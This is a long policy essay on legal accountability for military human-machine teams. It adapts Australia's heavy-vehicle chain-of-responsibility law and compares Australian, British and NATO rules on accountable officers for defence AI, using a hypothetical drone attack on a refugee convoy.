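Australia's Heavy Vehicle National Law governs vehicles of more than 4.5 tonnes. It came into force in 2014 and applies everywhere in the country except Western Australia and the Northern Territory, according to the National Transport Commission's guide *Heavy Vehicle National Law*. An updated version took effect on 1 August 2026.

The current text, Queensland Legislation's *Heavy Vehicle National Law (Queensland)* (2026), lists ten functions that make someone a party in the chain. They are employing the driver, engaging the driver as a contractor, operating the vehicle, scheduling the journey, managing the loading site, and sending, receiving, packing, loading or unloading the goods. The work people do counts for more than their job titles or contracts.

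Under the law, every party has a *primary duty* to do what is reasonably practicable to keep its transport activities safe. It must eliminate risks to the public, or minimise those it cannot reasonably eliminate, and it must not encourage a driver to speed or break the law, even indirectly. Several parties can owe a duty over the same matter, each to the extent that it can influence the outcome, and none can transfer its duty. Executives must also exercise due diligence, and a court can convict them even if nobody has charged their company.

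The driver is usually not in the chain. The National Heavy Vehicle Regulator's *Regulatory Advice* explains that drivers are in it only if they own and operate the vehicle or perform another of the listed functions. Drivers have separate duties, such as not driving while fatigued. The companies that design and build lorries are not on the list either.

"Reasonably practicable" means what a person could reasonably have done at the time. A court weighs how likely the harm was, how bad it could be, what the person knew or should have known about the risk and the ways of reducing it, and whether those ways were available and suitable. It also weighs their cost, including whether the cost was grossly disproportionate to the likelihood of the risk.

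An investigation may begin with a crash, a tip from the public or a pattern in the regulator's data. NHVR's *Primary Duty Investigations*, a policy for its officers, gives priority to deaths and serious injuries. Investigators can enter offices, seize records and examine electronic equipment. They collect evidence both for and against the suspect, and a separate prosecution team decides whether to bring charges.

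McInnes Wilson Lawyers' *Chain of Responsibility* describes a case in which this process led from the drivers to their employer. The company had not made sure that its drivers held valid licences, kept to speed limits and were fit to drive before each trip, and it had not trained them to calculate their driving and rest hours. It was fined $180,000, and the two men who scheduled the trips were also fined.

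The law divides breaches of the primary duty into three categories. NHVR's *Schedule of Infringement Penalties and Demerit Points 1 August 2026/30 June 2027* gives the current maximum penalties, in Australian dollars.

| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove | Maximum for an individual | Maximum for a corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | Conduct that recklessly exposed someone to a risk of death, serious injury or serious illness, without a reasonable excuse | $436,850, five years in prison, or both | $4,230,550 |
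| Category 2 | A breach of the duty that exposed someone to such a risk | $212,090 | $2,120,880 |
| Category 3 | A breach of the duty | $70,580 | $705,820 |

None of these offences requires that anyone be hurt. A company can break the law by sending out an exhausted driver, even if the driver gets home safely.

### The seven stages of the military version

Walker-Munro and Assaad keep the primary duty and the standard of reasonable practicability but replace the freight functions with seven stages in the life of a human-machine team. The duties they list at each stage are examples, not a complete code.

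| Stage | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Design | Get legal and ethical advice; question whether each automated function suits its purpose; build in compliance with domestic and international law |
| Manufacturing | Warn subcontractors that they may be liable; test components to industry standard or better; investigate every adverse incident fully |
| Testing | Test often in all the proposed environments; attach warnings about dangers that nobody can fix; make the system as safe as people are generally entitled to expect |
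| Contract negotiation | Write the intended uses and environments into the contract; disclose all possible safety issues; recognise that maintenance can also create liability |
| In service | Test for the intended operation and do not rely on the maker's tests; recognise that liability for defects can continue after handover; let only competent people operate the system |
| Domestic deployment | Make sure the system can operate lawfully; keep a human able to intervene at any time; follow the maker's instructions and the training |
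| International deployment | Take account of Australian and foreign law; keep a human able to intervene at any time; consider the security of information and technology abroad |

Walker-Munro and Assaad's proposal changes the freight scheme more than the word "adapt" suggests. They describe the original as imposing a duty on every person who interacts with a shipment, but the freight law doesn't cover most drivers, or any designers or makers in those roles. Their version adds designers and makers, and seems to add the operator too.

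The freight industry also knows its main dangers. In 2026, its regulator issued a new guide to meeting the primary duty, after two years of work with the industry, according to Owner Driver's *NHVR unveils updated Master Code*. A military regulator would have to write a similar guide from scratch. Until then, an engineer told to do whatever is "reasonably practicable" might not know how many tests are enough.

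### The convoy case from stage to stage

Suppose that investigators examine the attack on the refugee convoy under this scheme, and find a fault at every stage.

At the *design* stage, engineers chose to show a military icon on the cockpit display instead of the drones' pictures. A legal adviser could have told them that attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, which is hard to do from an icon. During *manufacturing*, a subcontractor supplied a heat-sensing camera without being told what it was for, and the camera could not pick out luggage on a hot roof.

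In testing, the company flew the drones over tanks and army lorries on a range but never over crowded buses. The contract described operations in open desert against armoured vehicles and did not mention roads that civilians might use to flee. Once the drones were in service, the air force relied on the company's test results and certified the pilot after a short course in which the drones made no errors.

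In the *domestic deployment* stage, an exercise at home, instructors reported that pilots had begun to approve targets without looking at the video, but nothing changed. Finally, in the *international deployment* stage, a commander sent the drones over a known refugee route and told pilots to decide within ten seconds.

The commander might answer that further checks were impracticable in war. Suppose the drones report 104 convoys as military during the campaign, four of which are civilian, and a second look from another angle takes three minutes. Checking every report would take a little over five hours. If the second look caught only half of the mistakes, it would save two civilian convoys, and five hours of flying is not grossly disproportionate to that. The answer could change if each extra pass exposed the crew to missiles or let most of the real targets escape, and the freight law gives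 no guidance on how to weigh a pilot's life against a civilian's.

The scheme's main advantage is that it covers engineers and testers, whom war crimes law usually does not. Under a primary duty modelled on the freight law, a prosecutor would need to prove only that the testers exposed people to a serious risk and could reasonably have reduced it.

Walker-Munro and Assaad also expect the standard to account fairly for where people work. Risks are easier to control from a designer's office than in a war zone, so a court would demand more of the designer. Precautions that are adequate in training may likewise be too weak for operations abroad.

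### Would it still matter who "made" the decision?

Walker-Munro and Assaad argue that a court would no longer need to decide whether the human or the machine made the decision, because it would examine all the earlier choices that led to the harm. This is largely true for people far from the cockpit. A court can find that the testers never tried the drones on buses, and it does not have to settle whose decision the attack was to do so. It also does not need to know what the pilot would have done with a different display.

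It is much less true for the pilot. Walker-Munro and Assaad write that a pilot who bombs without visually verifying the target "stands to carry some of the punishment". To judge the pilot fairly, a court would have to ask what the drones displayed, what else the pilot could see and how long the pilot had to decide. The freight law makes responsibility depend on each party's capacity to control the risk, and in a human-machine team that capacity depends on how the machine influenced the person.

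They also claim that under the scheme armed forces need not scrutinise the human's role in the decision cycle, since the inquiry concerns safeguards, "not the actions of the individual HMT" (human-machine team). Taken literally, this is inconsistent with punishing the pilot for not looking, unless the pilot's look is itself one of the safeguards. In that case somebody still has to scrutinise what the pilot did, and a safeguard missing seconds before the deaths will attract more attention than one missing from a test plan years earlier. The pilot could end up in a moral crumple zone inside a scheme meant to spread responsibility.

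Walker-Munro and Assaad reply in part that one person's liability may depend on another's, so that a soldier's failure in relying on faulty data is partly the result of the maker's failure to test. They also quote the ethicist Ross Bellaby, who argues that each party involved can be fully responsible for a harm, so responsibility does not have to be divided among them. This stops the company from using the pilot's fault as an excuse, but it does little to protect the pilot, who could still be fully blamed for a situation that others created.

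Freight law has a better solution, which Walker-Munro and Assaad do not take up. A military version could leave most operators out of the chain and give them a few specific duties, as freight law does with drivers. A pilot might commit an offence by ignoring a warning, or by skipping a check required by orders when there was time to do it. The general duty to make the team safe would then fall on the people who chose the display, the training and the ten seconds.

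### Does a duty of precaution replace blame?

Walker-Munro and Assaad's scheme would consider each person's mental state but not rely on it. Someone with diminished capacity would still owe the duty, and the incapacity would matter only to how far that person could fulfil it.

The freight law supports this only in part. A prosecutor can prove a Category 2 or Category 3 offence without showing recklessness, and the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Heavy Vehicle National Law (NSW)*, a guide for judges, notes that the law also contains many strict liability offences. But Category 1, the only breach of the primary duty punishable by prison, requires recklessness. To imprison the commander who set the ten-second limit, a prosecutor would still have to prove *mens rea*, in this case awareness of the risk to civilians, though that is easier to prove than an intention to attack them.

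The lesser offences preserve much of ordinary blameworthiness, because the three conditions of blame have rough counterparts in the freight law. Knowledge becomes what the person knew or ought to have known, suitable alternatives become the available ways of reducing the risk, and freedom to choose becomes the capacity to control it. A tester who had a month, a budget and a fleet of buses but never ran the obvious trial deserves some blame, even if they foresaw no deaths.

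An armed force that could easily have trained someone and did not is at fault, because it failed to take an easy precaution. Walker-Munro and Assaad understate this point when they write that questions of fault do not arise in such a case.

Under a chain of responsibility, the offence would be managing a risk badly rather than causing harm. A tester who skipped the bus trial would commit the same offence whether forty refugees died or none did, although a judge would presumably consider the deaths in sentencing. That offence accurately describes what the tester did, but it would poorly describe the conduct of a commander who knew that the people on the road were refugees and let the attack proceed. War crimes law would still have to cover the commander, and legislators should make sure that prosecutors cannot settle for a safety fine because it is easier to obtain.

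Copying the freight law too closely would also protect the armed force itself from prosecution, which Walker-Munro and Assaad expect it to face for inadequate training. The freight law binds each state that adopts it, but section 17 exempts the state itself, as distinct from its officers and employees, from criminal liability.

### A machine as another link

Walker-Munro and Assaad suggest that the chain could eventually include machines. If an artificial agent developed the kind of general intelligence that made it a moral agent, a court could examine whether the agent had taken reasonable precautions, as it would with a person.

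The condition about moral agency matters because an agent could be very capable without deserving blame for anything. The freight law also puts its duties on persons, including companies, and punishes them with fines and prison. Walker-Munro and Assaad ask how a penalty could be relevant to a machine, but do not answer it when they propose adding machines to the chain.

If machines were added to the chain early, a company could argue that the drones had most of the control and should bear most of the responsibility, because each party must fulfil its duty to the extent that it can control the matter. The rule against transferring duties would help to prevent this, and any military version should keep it. Until a machine can be blamed, it is better to treat its mistakes as risks that people must manage.

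### Can a human intervene "at any time"?

At both deployment stages, the human decision-maker must be able to intervene at any time. This requirement is stricter than the rest of the scheme, which requires only what is reasonably practicable, and it is often impossible to meet in combat.

To intervene usefully, a person has to notice a problem, understand it, choose a response and act, and the machine has to respond in time. If these steps take twelve seconds and the weapon strikes in eight, a working stop button won't prevent the strike. Even a minute may not help a crew trained to trust the machine, as the Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado showed.

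Intervention can also cause the harm, as it did in the destroyer case. A captain who can override the machine at any time needs training in when not to do so.

A more realistic rule would put the duty on whoever sets the system's pace. Before deployment, designers and commanders could identify the last moment at which a person can still stop an attack, and show that an ordinary crew has enough time and information before then. If not, the force could slow the system, restrict where it operates or keep it out of that mission. This would fit the chain of responsibility better than an absolute requirement that holds the operator responsible when it is not met.

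### Secrecy and the state of the art

Walker-Munro and Assaad concede that their scheme has a limited ability to deal with trade secrets, military secrecy and software that nobody can explain. They add that it may introduce a "state of the art" defence, which excuses a defect that no reasonably practicable test could have detected when the system was made or programmed.

This defence would not help a company that skipped obvious tests. If the drones misread one civilian convoy in fifty and the errors are independent, 149 trials with civilian convoys would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95). If they misread one in a thousand, it would take about 3,000 trials to have the same chance. A court might accept that nobody could stage that many, but it should ask whether the company could have simulated them.

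The maker's defence becomes much stronger when human and machine influence each other heavily, because errors then depend on what the person does. For example, the drones may misread a convoy only after a suspicious pilot has sent them back twice at low altitude, and the maker can reply that it could not have tested every way of directing a search. Tests with real pilots would reduce this problem but not remove it.

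The excuse should not last long, because under the freight law a person's duty depends on what they could reasonably have done at a particular time, so more is expected as people learn more. If the maker and the air force keep their duties after handover, as Walker-Munro and Assaad propose, neither can rely on what was known in the year of manufacture once a pilot has reported a misread bus.

On secrecy, they reply that Western courts have used rules of procedure to handle similar problems for decades. They support giving judges and tribunals adequate powers of inquiry and educating lawyers about AI. These measures are sensible, but a judge can examine only what an investigator has found. An investigator of the convoy attack would need a security clearance and access to the mission recordings and the company's test files, ideally before anyone had time to delete them.

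Secrecy also affects whether enforcement changes anyone's behaviour. The freight regulator may publish convictions and penalties, which warns other companies. If a closed court fined a drone manufacturer and kept the fine secret, its competitors would get no such warning.

### Work safety law in the armed forces

Walker-Munro and Assaad argue that armed forces could adopt the scheme without much disruption because they must already comply with work safety laws based on a similar standard. This is partly right in Australia, where the freight law already applies to military lorries, with some exceptions. For example, the Federal Register of Legislation's *Australian Defence Force Class 1 and 3 Heavy Vehicle Exemption Notice 2026* (2026) exempts certain vehicles from limits on mass and dimensions.

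Prosecutors have also charged the Department of Defence under the Work Health and Safety Act 2011. Safety Solutions' *Soldier death sees Defence Dept charged* (2019) reports three charges after Private Jason Challis was shot dead in a live-fire exercise in 2017. *Defence charged over double road fatality* (2023), from the federal work safety regulator Comcare, describes another charge, over a heavy recovery vehicle that rolled over during an exercise and killed two soldiers. The Act also covers military suppliers. Comcare's *Thales charged over Bendigo fatality* (2022) reports that Thales was charged over the death of a worker at a factory that makes protected vehicles.

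These cases all arose in Australia. Operations abroad are different, because section 12D of the Act allows the Chief of the Defence Force to exempt military activities from particular provisions. The Chief made the current general exemption in 2023 with the employment minister's approval (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023). It keeps the basic duty of safety but exempts warlike and non-warlike operations, which it defines as taking place outside Australia, from sections 38 and 39. The explanatory statement to the previous version says these sections cover incident notification and site preservation (Federal Register of Legislation, 2012).

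A chain of responsibility depends on these two duties. If nobody has to report the attack on the convoy or preserve the drones' data, an investigator may have nothing to trace. There are good reasons not to make troops guard an accident site under fire, but the exemption covers more than that. In 2013 the human rights committee of the Parliament of Australia asked why the Chief had exempted operations entirely when he could have modified the rules, for example by allowing more time to report. The 2023 version kept the complete exemption. For a human-machine team, copying the machine's logs when it returns to base would be a practical compromise.

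The declaration also removes defence members' right to stop unsafe work. This is understandable, since soldiers cannot have a general right to leave a battle. A pilot who distrusts the drones therefore has less power to refuse than a factory worker who distrusts a press, and a court should consider this when deciding what the pilot could reasonably have done.

A military chain of responsibility would be weak if the head of the armed force could end a prosecution by exempting an activity from the law. In the New Zealand case *NZDF v WorkSafe*, which followed the death of a soldier, the defence force argued that its chief had declared the activity "operational". If the declaration covered what the soldier was doing, the safety law did not apply and the prosecution had to stop.

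### The need for an independent enforcer

Walker-Munro and Assaad describe an investigation of the whole chain after an accident but do not say who should conduct it. Armed forces are poorly placed to investigate alone, because the evidence may implicate the senior officers who bought the system or set its limits.

A recent helicopter crash is a useful test of the alternative, partly because it involved a machine that affected what pilots saw. On 28 July 2023 an Australian Army MRH-90 Taipan crashed into the sea off Queensland during an exercise, killing all four soldiers on board. Comcare began investigating the Department of Defence four days later. It sent federal prosecutors two briefs of evidence, one on how the department managed fatigue and one on TopOwl, the pilots' helmet system, according to Michael West Media's *Defence might have broken the law in fatal Taipan crash* (2026). An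 inquiry limited to the pilots' last movements would have missed both subjects.

The case has not led to a trial. One Nation, a political party whose senator had obtained documents on the crash, reports in *Claims of Defence Safety Act Breaches Before Taipan Crash Surface* that prosecutors declined to charge the department. In June 2026 Comcare's chief executive, Colin Radford, told a parliamentary inquiry that the regulator still thought there should be a prosecution. The normal two-year limit for bringing charges had expired by then, but Radford said other inquiries into the crash might extend it (Shepparton News' *Defence might have broken the law in fatal Taipan crash*).

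The Taipan case suggests that an outside regulator can investigate armed forces seriously and still be unable to get a case to court. A two-year limit on bringing charges may be far too short for a failure involving several companies, classified software and an operation abroad, so a military scheme would need a longer one. The prosecutor should also have to give reasons for rejecting the regulator's recommendation, so that the public can tell whether the evidence was weak or the defendant was too important.

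### Can a safety duty protect foreign civilians?

Australian work safety law requires organisations to protect their workers and also to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their work does not put other people at risk. The freight law likewise protects anyone on or near a road. The Work Health and Safety Act must also have some effect abroad, or the Chief would have had no reason to exempt warlike operations from parts of it. One could therefore argue that the air force already owes the refugees a safety duty.

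The argument would face serious obstacles in practice. Section 12D also provides that the Act does not require anyone to do anything that would prejudice Australia's defence, and a government lawyer would surely cite this if a regulator questioned how the air force chose its targets. The prosecutions described above all concerned the deaths of soldiers or workers in Australia.

The government has also weakened the Act where foreign civilians are most likely to need it. Operation Sovereign Borders is Australia's military-led campaign to stop unauthorised arrivals by boat. *Work Health and Safety (Operation Sovereign Borders) Declaration 2024*, a guide by the law firm Sprintlaw, explains that the Chief suspended parts of sections 28 and 29 for certain operations involving vessels and people at sea. Those parts require workers and others at a workplace to take reasonable care for their own safety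 and not to endanger other people. The employer's duty remained, but the suspension shows how easily a safety duty to outsiders can be reduced.

A duty to civilians in war also needs different wording. A freight company must eliminate risks to the public where it reasonably can, whereas the law of war permits some attacks that will foreseeably kill civilians. If legislators copied the freight duty, courts would have to condemn lawful attacks or interpret "reasonably practicable" so loosely that it excused almost everything. A better duty would require precautions against specific failures that make an attack unlawful or mistaken, such as misidentifying a civilian vehicle or relying on an outdated record of a building.

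Even a successful prosecution would not compensate anyone, because fines go to the government and the Work Health and Safety Act does not let victims sue for a breach. Walker-Munro and Assaad want their scheme to provide restitution as well as punishment, and say that a breach could lead to civil action. But they do not explain how a refugee's family would bring a claim against a foreign air force. For the duty to protect such people, the legislation will have to state that the force owes it to them. It should also let their families and aid organisations report an attack directly to the regulator, as anyone in Australia can report a dangerous lorry.

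## Can a named officer stay answerable as a system changes hands?

The refugees' families could not report the attack to anyone until they knew who was in charge of the drones. The official who bought the drones may have moved to another post years earlier, and the people who updated the software may never have met the pilot. Under a policy the Australian Department of Defence published in March 2026, one identifiable official should answer for the drones at every moment of their working life. The policy already applies, and it is simpler than a chain of responsibility.

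### The Australian policy

The policy covers AI from the first research to decommissioning. It defines the Accountable Officer as the official accountable for a capability "in its present state in the technology life cycle". When the drones pass from the people who bought them to the air force, a new person becomes the Accountable Officer. Before the transfer, the outgoing officer must tell the successor about the system's risks, limitations and controls. The two officers must also document the transfer.

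Accountable Officers can delegate work through the chain of command if they record the delegation, but they remain accountable for the result, and nobody can pass accountability to a technology. Former Accountable Officers still answer for the decisions they made in the job, and every other official answers for their own contribution.

The officer must also choose a suitable control model and make sure users are trained for it. For the drones, the officer might choose close supervision, in which the pilot checks the video behind every classification, or human-machine teaming, in which pilot and drones continually redirect each other. This may be the officer's most important decision, because it largely determines what the pilot can know before firing. The outgoing officer must explain the control model's functions and limitations to the successor. The policy does not require a record of why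 the officer chose that model, though an investigator would want this information most.

### Britain and NATO

In its 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence says the operator is not solely responsible for how an AI system behaves. Managers must identify a responsible person for each factor that contributes to the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. They must also state who is ultimately accountable in each setting where the system will be used, and check this again if the setting changes. If the air force had tested the drones only in open desert, sending them over a refugee road would have required managers to check again who was accountable.

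Each major defence organisation also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, or RAISO. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations that have one, including the Army, the Royal Air Force and the ministry's own police. A RAISO sets up procedures, oversees training and submits a yearly statement of assurance, but does not test or certify systems and is not responsible for deploying them. After an attack on a convoy, a RAISO could explain how the air force was supposed to check its AI, but somebody else would have to explain why these drones were flying. The ministry does not expect its suppliers to appoint RAISOs, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, although many have similar posts.

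When a British system changes hands, the outgoing RAISO must make sure that the receiving organisation has proper arrangements for accountability, and the new RAISO must understand and accept the risk. The directive also requires more senior approval for riskier projects. An organisation can approve a project with a moderate ethical risk itself, but a severe or critical risk goes to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Australia's policy does not tie the level of approval to the level of risk in this way.

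NATO's rule, one of the principles its members endorsed in 2021, is much shorter: "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability". The principle does not specify a post or require a document. In its revised 2024 strategy, NATO listed accountability in human-machine teaming among the issues that needed its attention, so its members evidently did not think the principle had settled the matter.

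### One system from purchase to strike

Suppose a project director in the department buys the convoy drones and a senior air force official later takes them over. The Australian policy gives only examples of who might be an Accountable Officer, so these two posts are assumptions.

| Event | Who is answerable | What should prove it |
|---|---|---|
| The department buys the drones | The project director, as Accountable Officer | A written acceptance of the risks, including an error rate of one civilian convoy in fifty |
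| The air force takes the drones into service | The air force official, as the new Accountable Officer; the project director still answers for the purchase | A transfer record, with a description of the control model |
| A squadron trains its pilots | The air force official, and the squadron's commander for the training itself | A written delegation |
| The maker updates the software | The air force official | No document that the policy specifically requires |
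| The pilot attacks the convoy | The air force official for the drones' AI; the mission commander and the pilot for their own decisions | Orders, cockpit recordings and training files, none of which the policy specifies |

The air force can most easily lose track of a system's risks when the software is updated. Suppose the maker retrains the software to find camouflaged lorries, and the new version misreads one civilian convoy in ten. Across 200 civilian convoys, the air force should now expect about 20 mistakes instead of four. But the drones have not changed hands, so nobody has to write a transfer record, and the squadron's file still contains the old error rate. The general duty to document risks arguably covers the new version, but the policy does not mention software updates.

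Britain's directive requires testers to check both the new behaviour and the old after an update, because retraining can make a system worse at something it used to do well. In fifty trials with civilian convoys, the new software would make about five errors, compared with one before the update. Australia could get a similar result by treating every substantial update as a handover, even if the same officer stays in the post. The officer would then have to accept the new risks in writing or refuse the update.

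The Accountable Officer may have no part in the chain of command that ordered the mission that led to the attack. In Australia, the chief of each service normally acts as capability manager for its equipment, while a separate joint headquarters commands most operations. The Accountable Officer can explain what the drones could do, and the mission commander why they flew over that road. Unless somebody connects the two explanations, each can truthfully say that the other made the decision that mattered.

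### Answerable, blameworthy or liable?

An Accountable Officer has to explain what happened, but the policy attaches no punishment to the role. It lists the outside bodies that oversee the department, such as parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security. These bodies can demand documents or criticise the department in public, but none can convict an officer or order compensation for a refugee's family.

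A department also cannot create a crime by publishing a policy. The air force official could be charged with performing a duty negligently, and a civilian official could be dismissed for misconduct, but in each case somebody would have to prove a breach of rules that existed before the policy. In a civil claim, a missing transfer record could help show that the department had been careless, provided the immunities that protect armed forces did not bar the claim.

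Blameworthiness depends on the person. An officer who took over the drones a week before the attack and received a misleading file owes the public an explanation but may deserve no blame. The policy resembles the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens proposed, because the officer agrees in advance to answer for outcomes they cannot foresee. In a policy brief, Assaad and Hepworth (2025) define responsible military AI by whether people's decisions and actions are traceable and accountable across a system's life, and deliberately leave ethics aside. Tracing a decision to someone is useful but does not show that the person decided badly.

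Documents can connect the two, because an officer who accepted in writing that the drones misread one civilian convoy in fifty cannot later claim ignorance. Recklessness about the circumstances of an offence can be enough to establish fault under Australian criminal law, so the written acceptance could become important evidence for the prosecution.

This gives officers a reason to keep the file vague. An officer can meet a duty to mention limitations by writing "performance may vary in complex environments", which is almost no evidence of what the officer knew. The department should therefore require error rates and a list of the settings in which nobody has tested the system.

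### Does the officer know enough to deserve blame?

The policy also requires that an AI system's outputs be traceable to its inputs. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) argues that this is impossible for systems that learn in the field. Its example is electronic warfare (EW) equipment that jams enemy drones and updates its threat data by the hour. Even the developers of leading AI models cannot trace an output through billions of parameters. If officials must answer personally for behaviour that nobody can predict, they will sensibly refuse to field such equipment, and troops may die for lack of it.

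The author's company works on these systems, so the author has a stake in the argument, but the argument is good. The article proposes that officials should answer for how rigorously they tested a system and how they arranged human supervision, just as soldiers answer for whether they behaved reasonably. This is the right test for deciding whether to punish an official, but it would be too narrow for deciding who must explain an accident, because the public most needs an explanation when nobody expected the outcome. The article also accepts that the stricter standard suits AI used in lethal attacks, which would include the convoy drones.

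Locking the software before a mission solves only part of the problem. Defence Connect's *Artificial intelligence in the defence context* points out that a weapon may follow fixed rules that came from a training process rather than an engineer. An officer could then trace the attack to a rule but be unable to learn why the rule existed. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision in terms people understand, and relies on testing to show how well a system performs overall. A British officer can therefore know the risk of a mistake without knowing the cause of any particular one, and knowing the risk is enough for blame if it was high and avoidable.

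Officers may also misjudge a machine because they think of it as a soldier. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that US commanders should treat AI agents as subordinates but must own every authority and risk themselves, because an agent cannot be answerable. Nichols bases this partly on a hobby of running dozens of agents on home computers to find underpriced hardware. The article also reports tests in which an Anthropic model completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older could do. A human subordinate who could do the first task would almost certainly manage the second, so a commander's ordinary sense of what subordinates can be trusted with is a poor guide to what an agent can be trusted with.

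### Does the officer have the power to stop it?

An officer who knows about a danger deserves blame for it only if they could have done something about it. Under the British directive, if a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, people must take it out of use until somebody at the appropriate level has reviewed it. The Australian policy makes the officer responsible for controls and training but does not state that the officer can ground the drones.

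Rank makes this harder. A squadron commander may know exactly how the drones fail but lack the authority to withdraw them from a campaign, while the chief of the air force has that authority but may never have looked at the cockpit display. If the department names the commander, it risks creating another moral crumple zone, and if it names the chief, the chief can plead ignorance. It would probably be best to name an officer senior enough to suspend the system and require the squadrons to report its errors directly to that officer, who after the first report would both know about the failures and be able to act on them.

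### Ninety seconds to approve an ally's recommendation

In The Cove's ninety-second example, an Australian commander in a coalition headquarters receives the partner's recommendation on one of seven listed targets at 2.47 in the morning. The commander has met none of the partner's intelligence staff, who spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The model's reported confidence is 0.94, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to give advice.

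The commander asks the legal officer whether they are working to the partner's standard or Australia's, asks the partner's staff a question, and approves the strike. The strike goes as planned, but the commander thinks about it for the next six months.

The score of 0.94 is weaker evidence than it seems. If the model's confidence matches how often it is right, about six in a hundred recommendations with that score are wrong. If all seven targets had the same score and errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake on the list would be 1 − 0.94⁷, or about 35 per cent. The commander also cannot find out in ninety seconds whether the model's confidence matches its record.

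The Cove drafts five procedures that units could try while they wait for official doctrine:

1. *Call and response.* The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and any warning about the data. The commander acknowledges each one before approving.
2. *Bias flag.* Staff mark a recommendation if the origin of the training data is unknown, a partner supplied it, or somebody recently updated the model. The flag does not stop the strike, but it means more documentation and may trigger a review.
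3. *Second pair of eyes.* A second person must approve the strike if the expected harm to civilians is above a set level or a partner made the recommendation.
4. *Legal script.* The legal officer asks whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, whether the expected harm is proportionate, where the data came from, and whether Australian rules permit the strike whatever the partner's standard. The last question is what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.
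5. *Review afterwards.* The unit records the model, the score, the checks and any flag, and sends the record up to be compared with others.

These procedures would make it much easier to establish who knew what. The first question in the legal script is particularly valuable because the commander has to say whether they have any view of the target apart from the machine's. A commander who answers no can no longer claim to have checked independently. The draft should add that the commander must then hold fire unless waiting would put people in immediate danger.

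Time is the main difficulty. Five questions in thirty seconds leave six seconds for each question and its answer, enough to recite a script but hardly enough to think about proportionality. A second approver who has to be briefed from the beginning may trust the first. Staff might also soon stop noticing the bias flag, because it applies to everything a partner supplies and could appear on nearly every recommendation in a coalition headquarters.

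The procedures could make the commander's position worse. A recording of the commander calmly acknowledging four items would look like careful judgement, but it might show only that the commander can repeat what they hear. Investigators should ask who decided that ninety seconds was enough. The Cove reminds commanders that they can say no. If a unit wants commanders to believe this, it should record refusals without treating them as failures.

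### Who answers for a partner's machine?

The Australian policy covers AI for use by the country's defence organisations, so an Australian official should answer for the partner's tool too. But that official cannot honestly accept risks that the partner has not disclosed. According to The Cove, Australian commanders in coalitions still answer to Australian law, but in practice they follow whichever standard the partner has built into the tool.

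The UK Ministry of Defence has a clearer rule. Before British forces use foreign AI, the RAISO or a local delegate must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and somebody must provide a statement of assurance. The duty is weaker when Britain gives its own AI to an ally. The RAISO *should* check, as far as possible, that the ally will use it in line with British policy, but the directive uses "should" for good practice that is not compulsory. The ministry describes the details of working with partners as "a live discussion".

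The rule for foreign AI is sound, but an ally may find it hard to follow in a war. A partner may refuse to reveal its training data, and refusing to use the partner's tool could mean leaving the partner's headquarters. The model can also change without the ally having a say. The Cove cites an early 2026 dispute in which the US government ended its contract with Anthropic and the two sides went to court, while Australia was still writing its doctrine. It calls for a new legal review whenever the model is updated.

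These problems will soon affect equipment as well as software in a headquarters. In May 2026 Australia, Britain and the United States chose AI-enabled payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles as the first signature project of the technology-sharing part of their AUKUS pact, with deliveries expected from 2027 (Australian Institute of International Affairs, *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*). *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, by Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, lists allocating responsibility across national and organisational boundaries among the challenges of such projects. The three governments would find it far easier to settle part of this before delivery than after an accident. In the contract, they could name one accountable official in each country and promise to tell all three about every update and known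 error.

### A policy without penalties

Requiring a named officer does little if nobody checks that the name is on file. The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) notes that the policy has little detail on compliance, monitoring, resources or reporting, and compares it to a statement of intent. The policy also lacks implementation plans like those Britain and the United States have published.

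Britain's more detailed directive has not solved the problem of enforcement either. Its covering note describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that cannot yet comply are to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. A year later the ministry reported that its work on responsible AI was still at a formative stage. The RAISOs all identified a shortage of skilled people as the greatest difficulty. An officer without expert staff may satisfy the procedure by signing for a risk they do not understand, and then have a good excuse if something goes wrong.

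An outside check would help. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), on the Australian Defence Force, warns that automation bias is eroding the human role and calls for a way to audit important decisions made with AI. Such audits should include attacks that went well, because a commander who approves a strike without checking behaves no better when it happens to succeed.

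*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations* (Chateigner, 2026) combines named roles with other safeguards, including hostile audits that use tests the developers have not seen and stricter thresholds for riskier deployments. Chateigner considered how these safeguards might have changed eight real cases between 1988 and 2025. Each safeguard addressed a kind of failure that had occurred, but none was sufficient alone. Reasoning about what might have happened is weaker evidence than a trial of the safeguards, but the conclusion fits the convoy case. Investigators could use a transfer record to identify whom to question about the drones, but the record would not have shown the pilot the luggage on the roofs.

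## What human controls, tests and records should the rules require?

Rules on human control, testing and records can prevent some unlawful attacks and affect what anyone can prove about the others. With the drones' video and three minutes to watch it, the pilot might have seen the luggage. If the pilot had watched the video and fired anyway, a prosecutor would have a much stronger case. If the air force had provided neither the video nor the time, investigators could ask who made that choice. The United States first adopted rules of this kind for autonomous weapons in 2012, and in 2026 its president and Congress both set out to change them.

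### Human judgement under US policy

The current US directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not say what level is appropriate. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the United States told the UN in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting. A person can assess the area, decide to launch a weapon and then let it operate without manual control.

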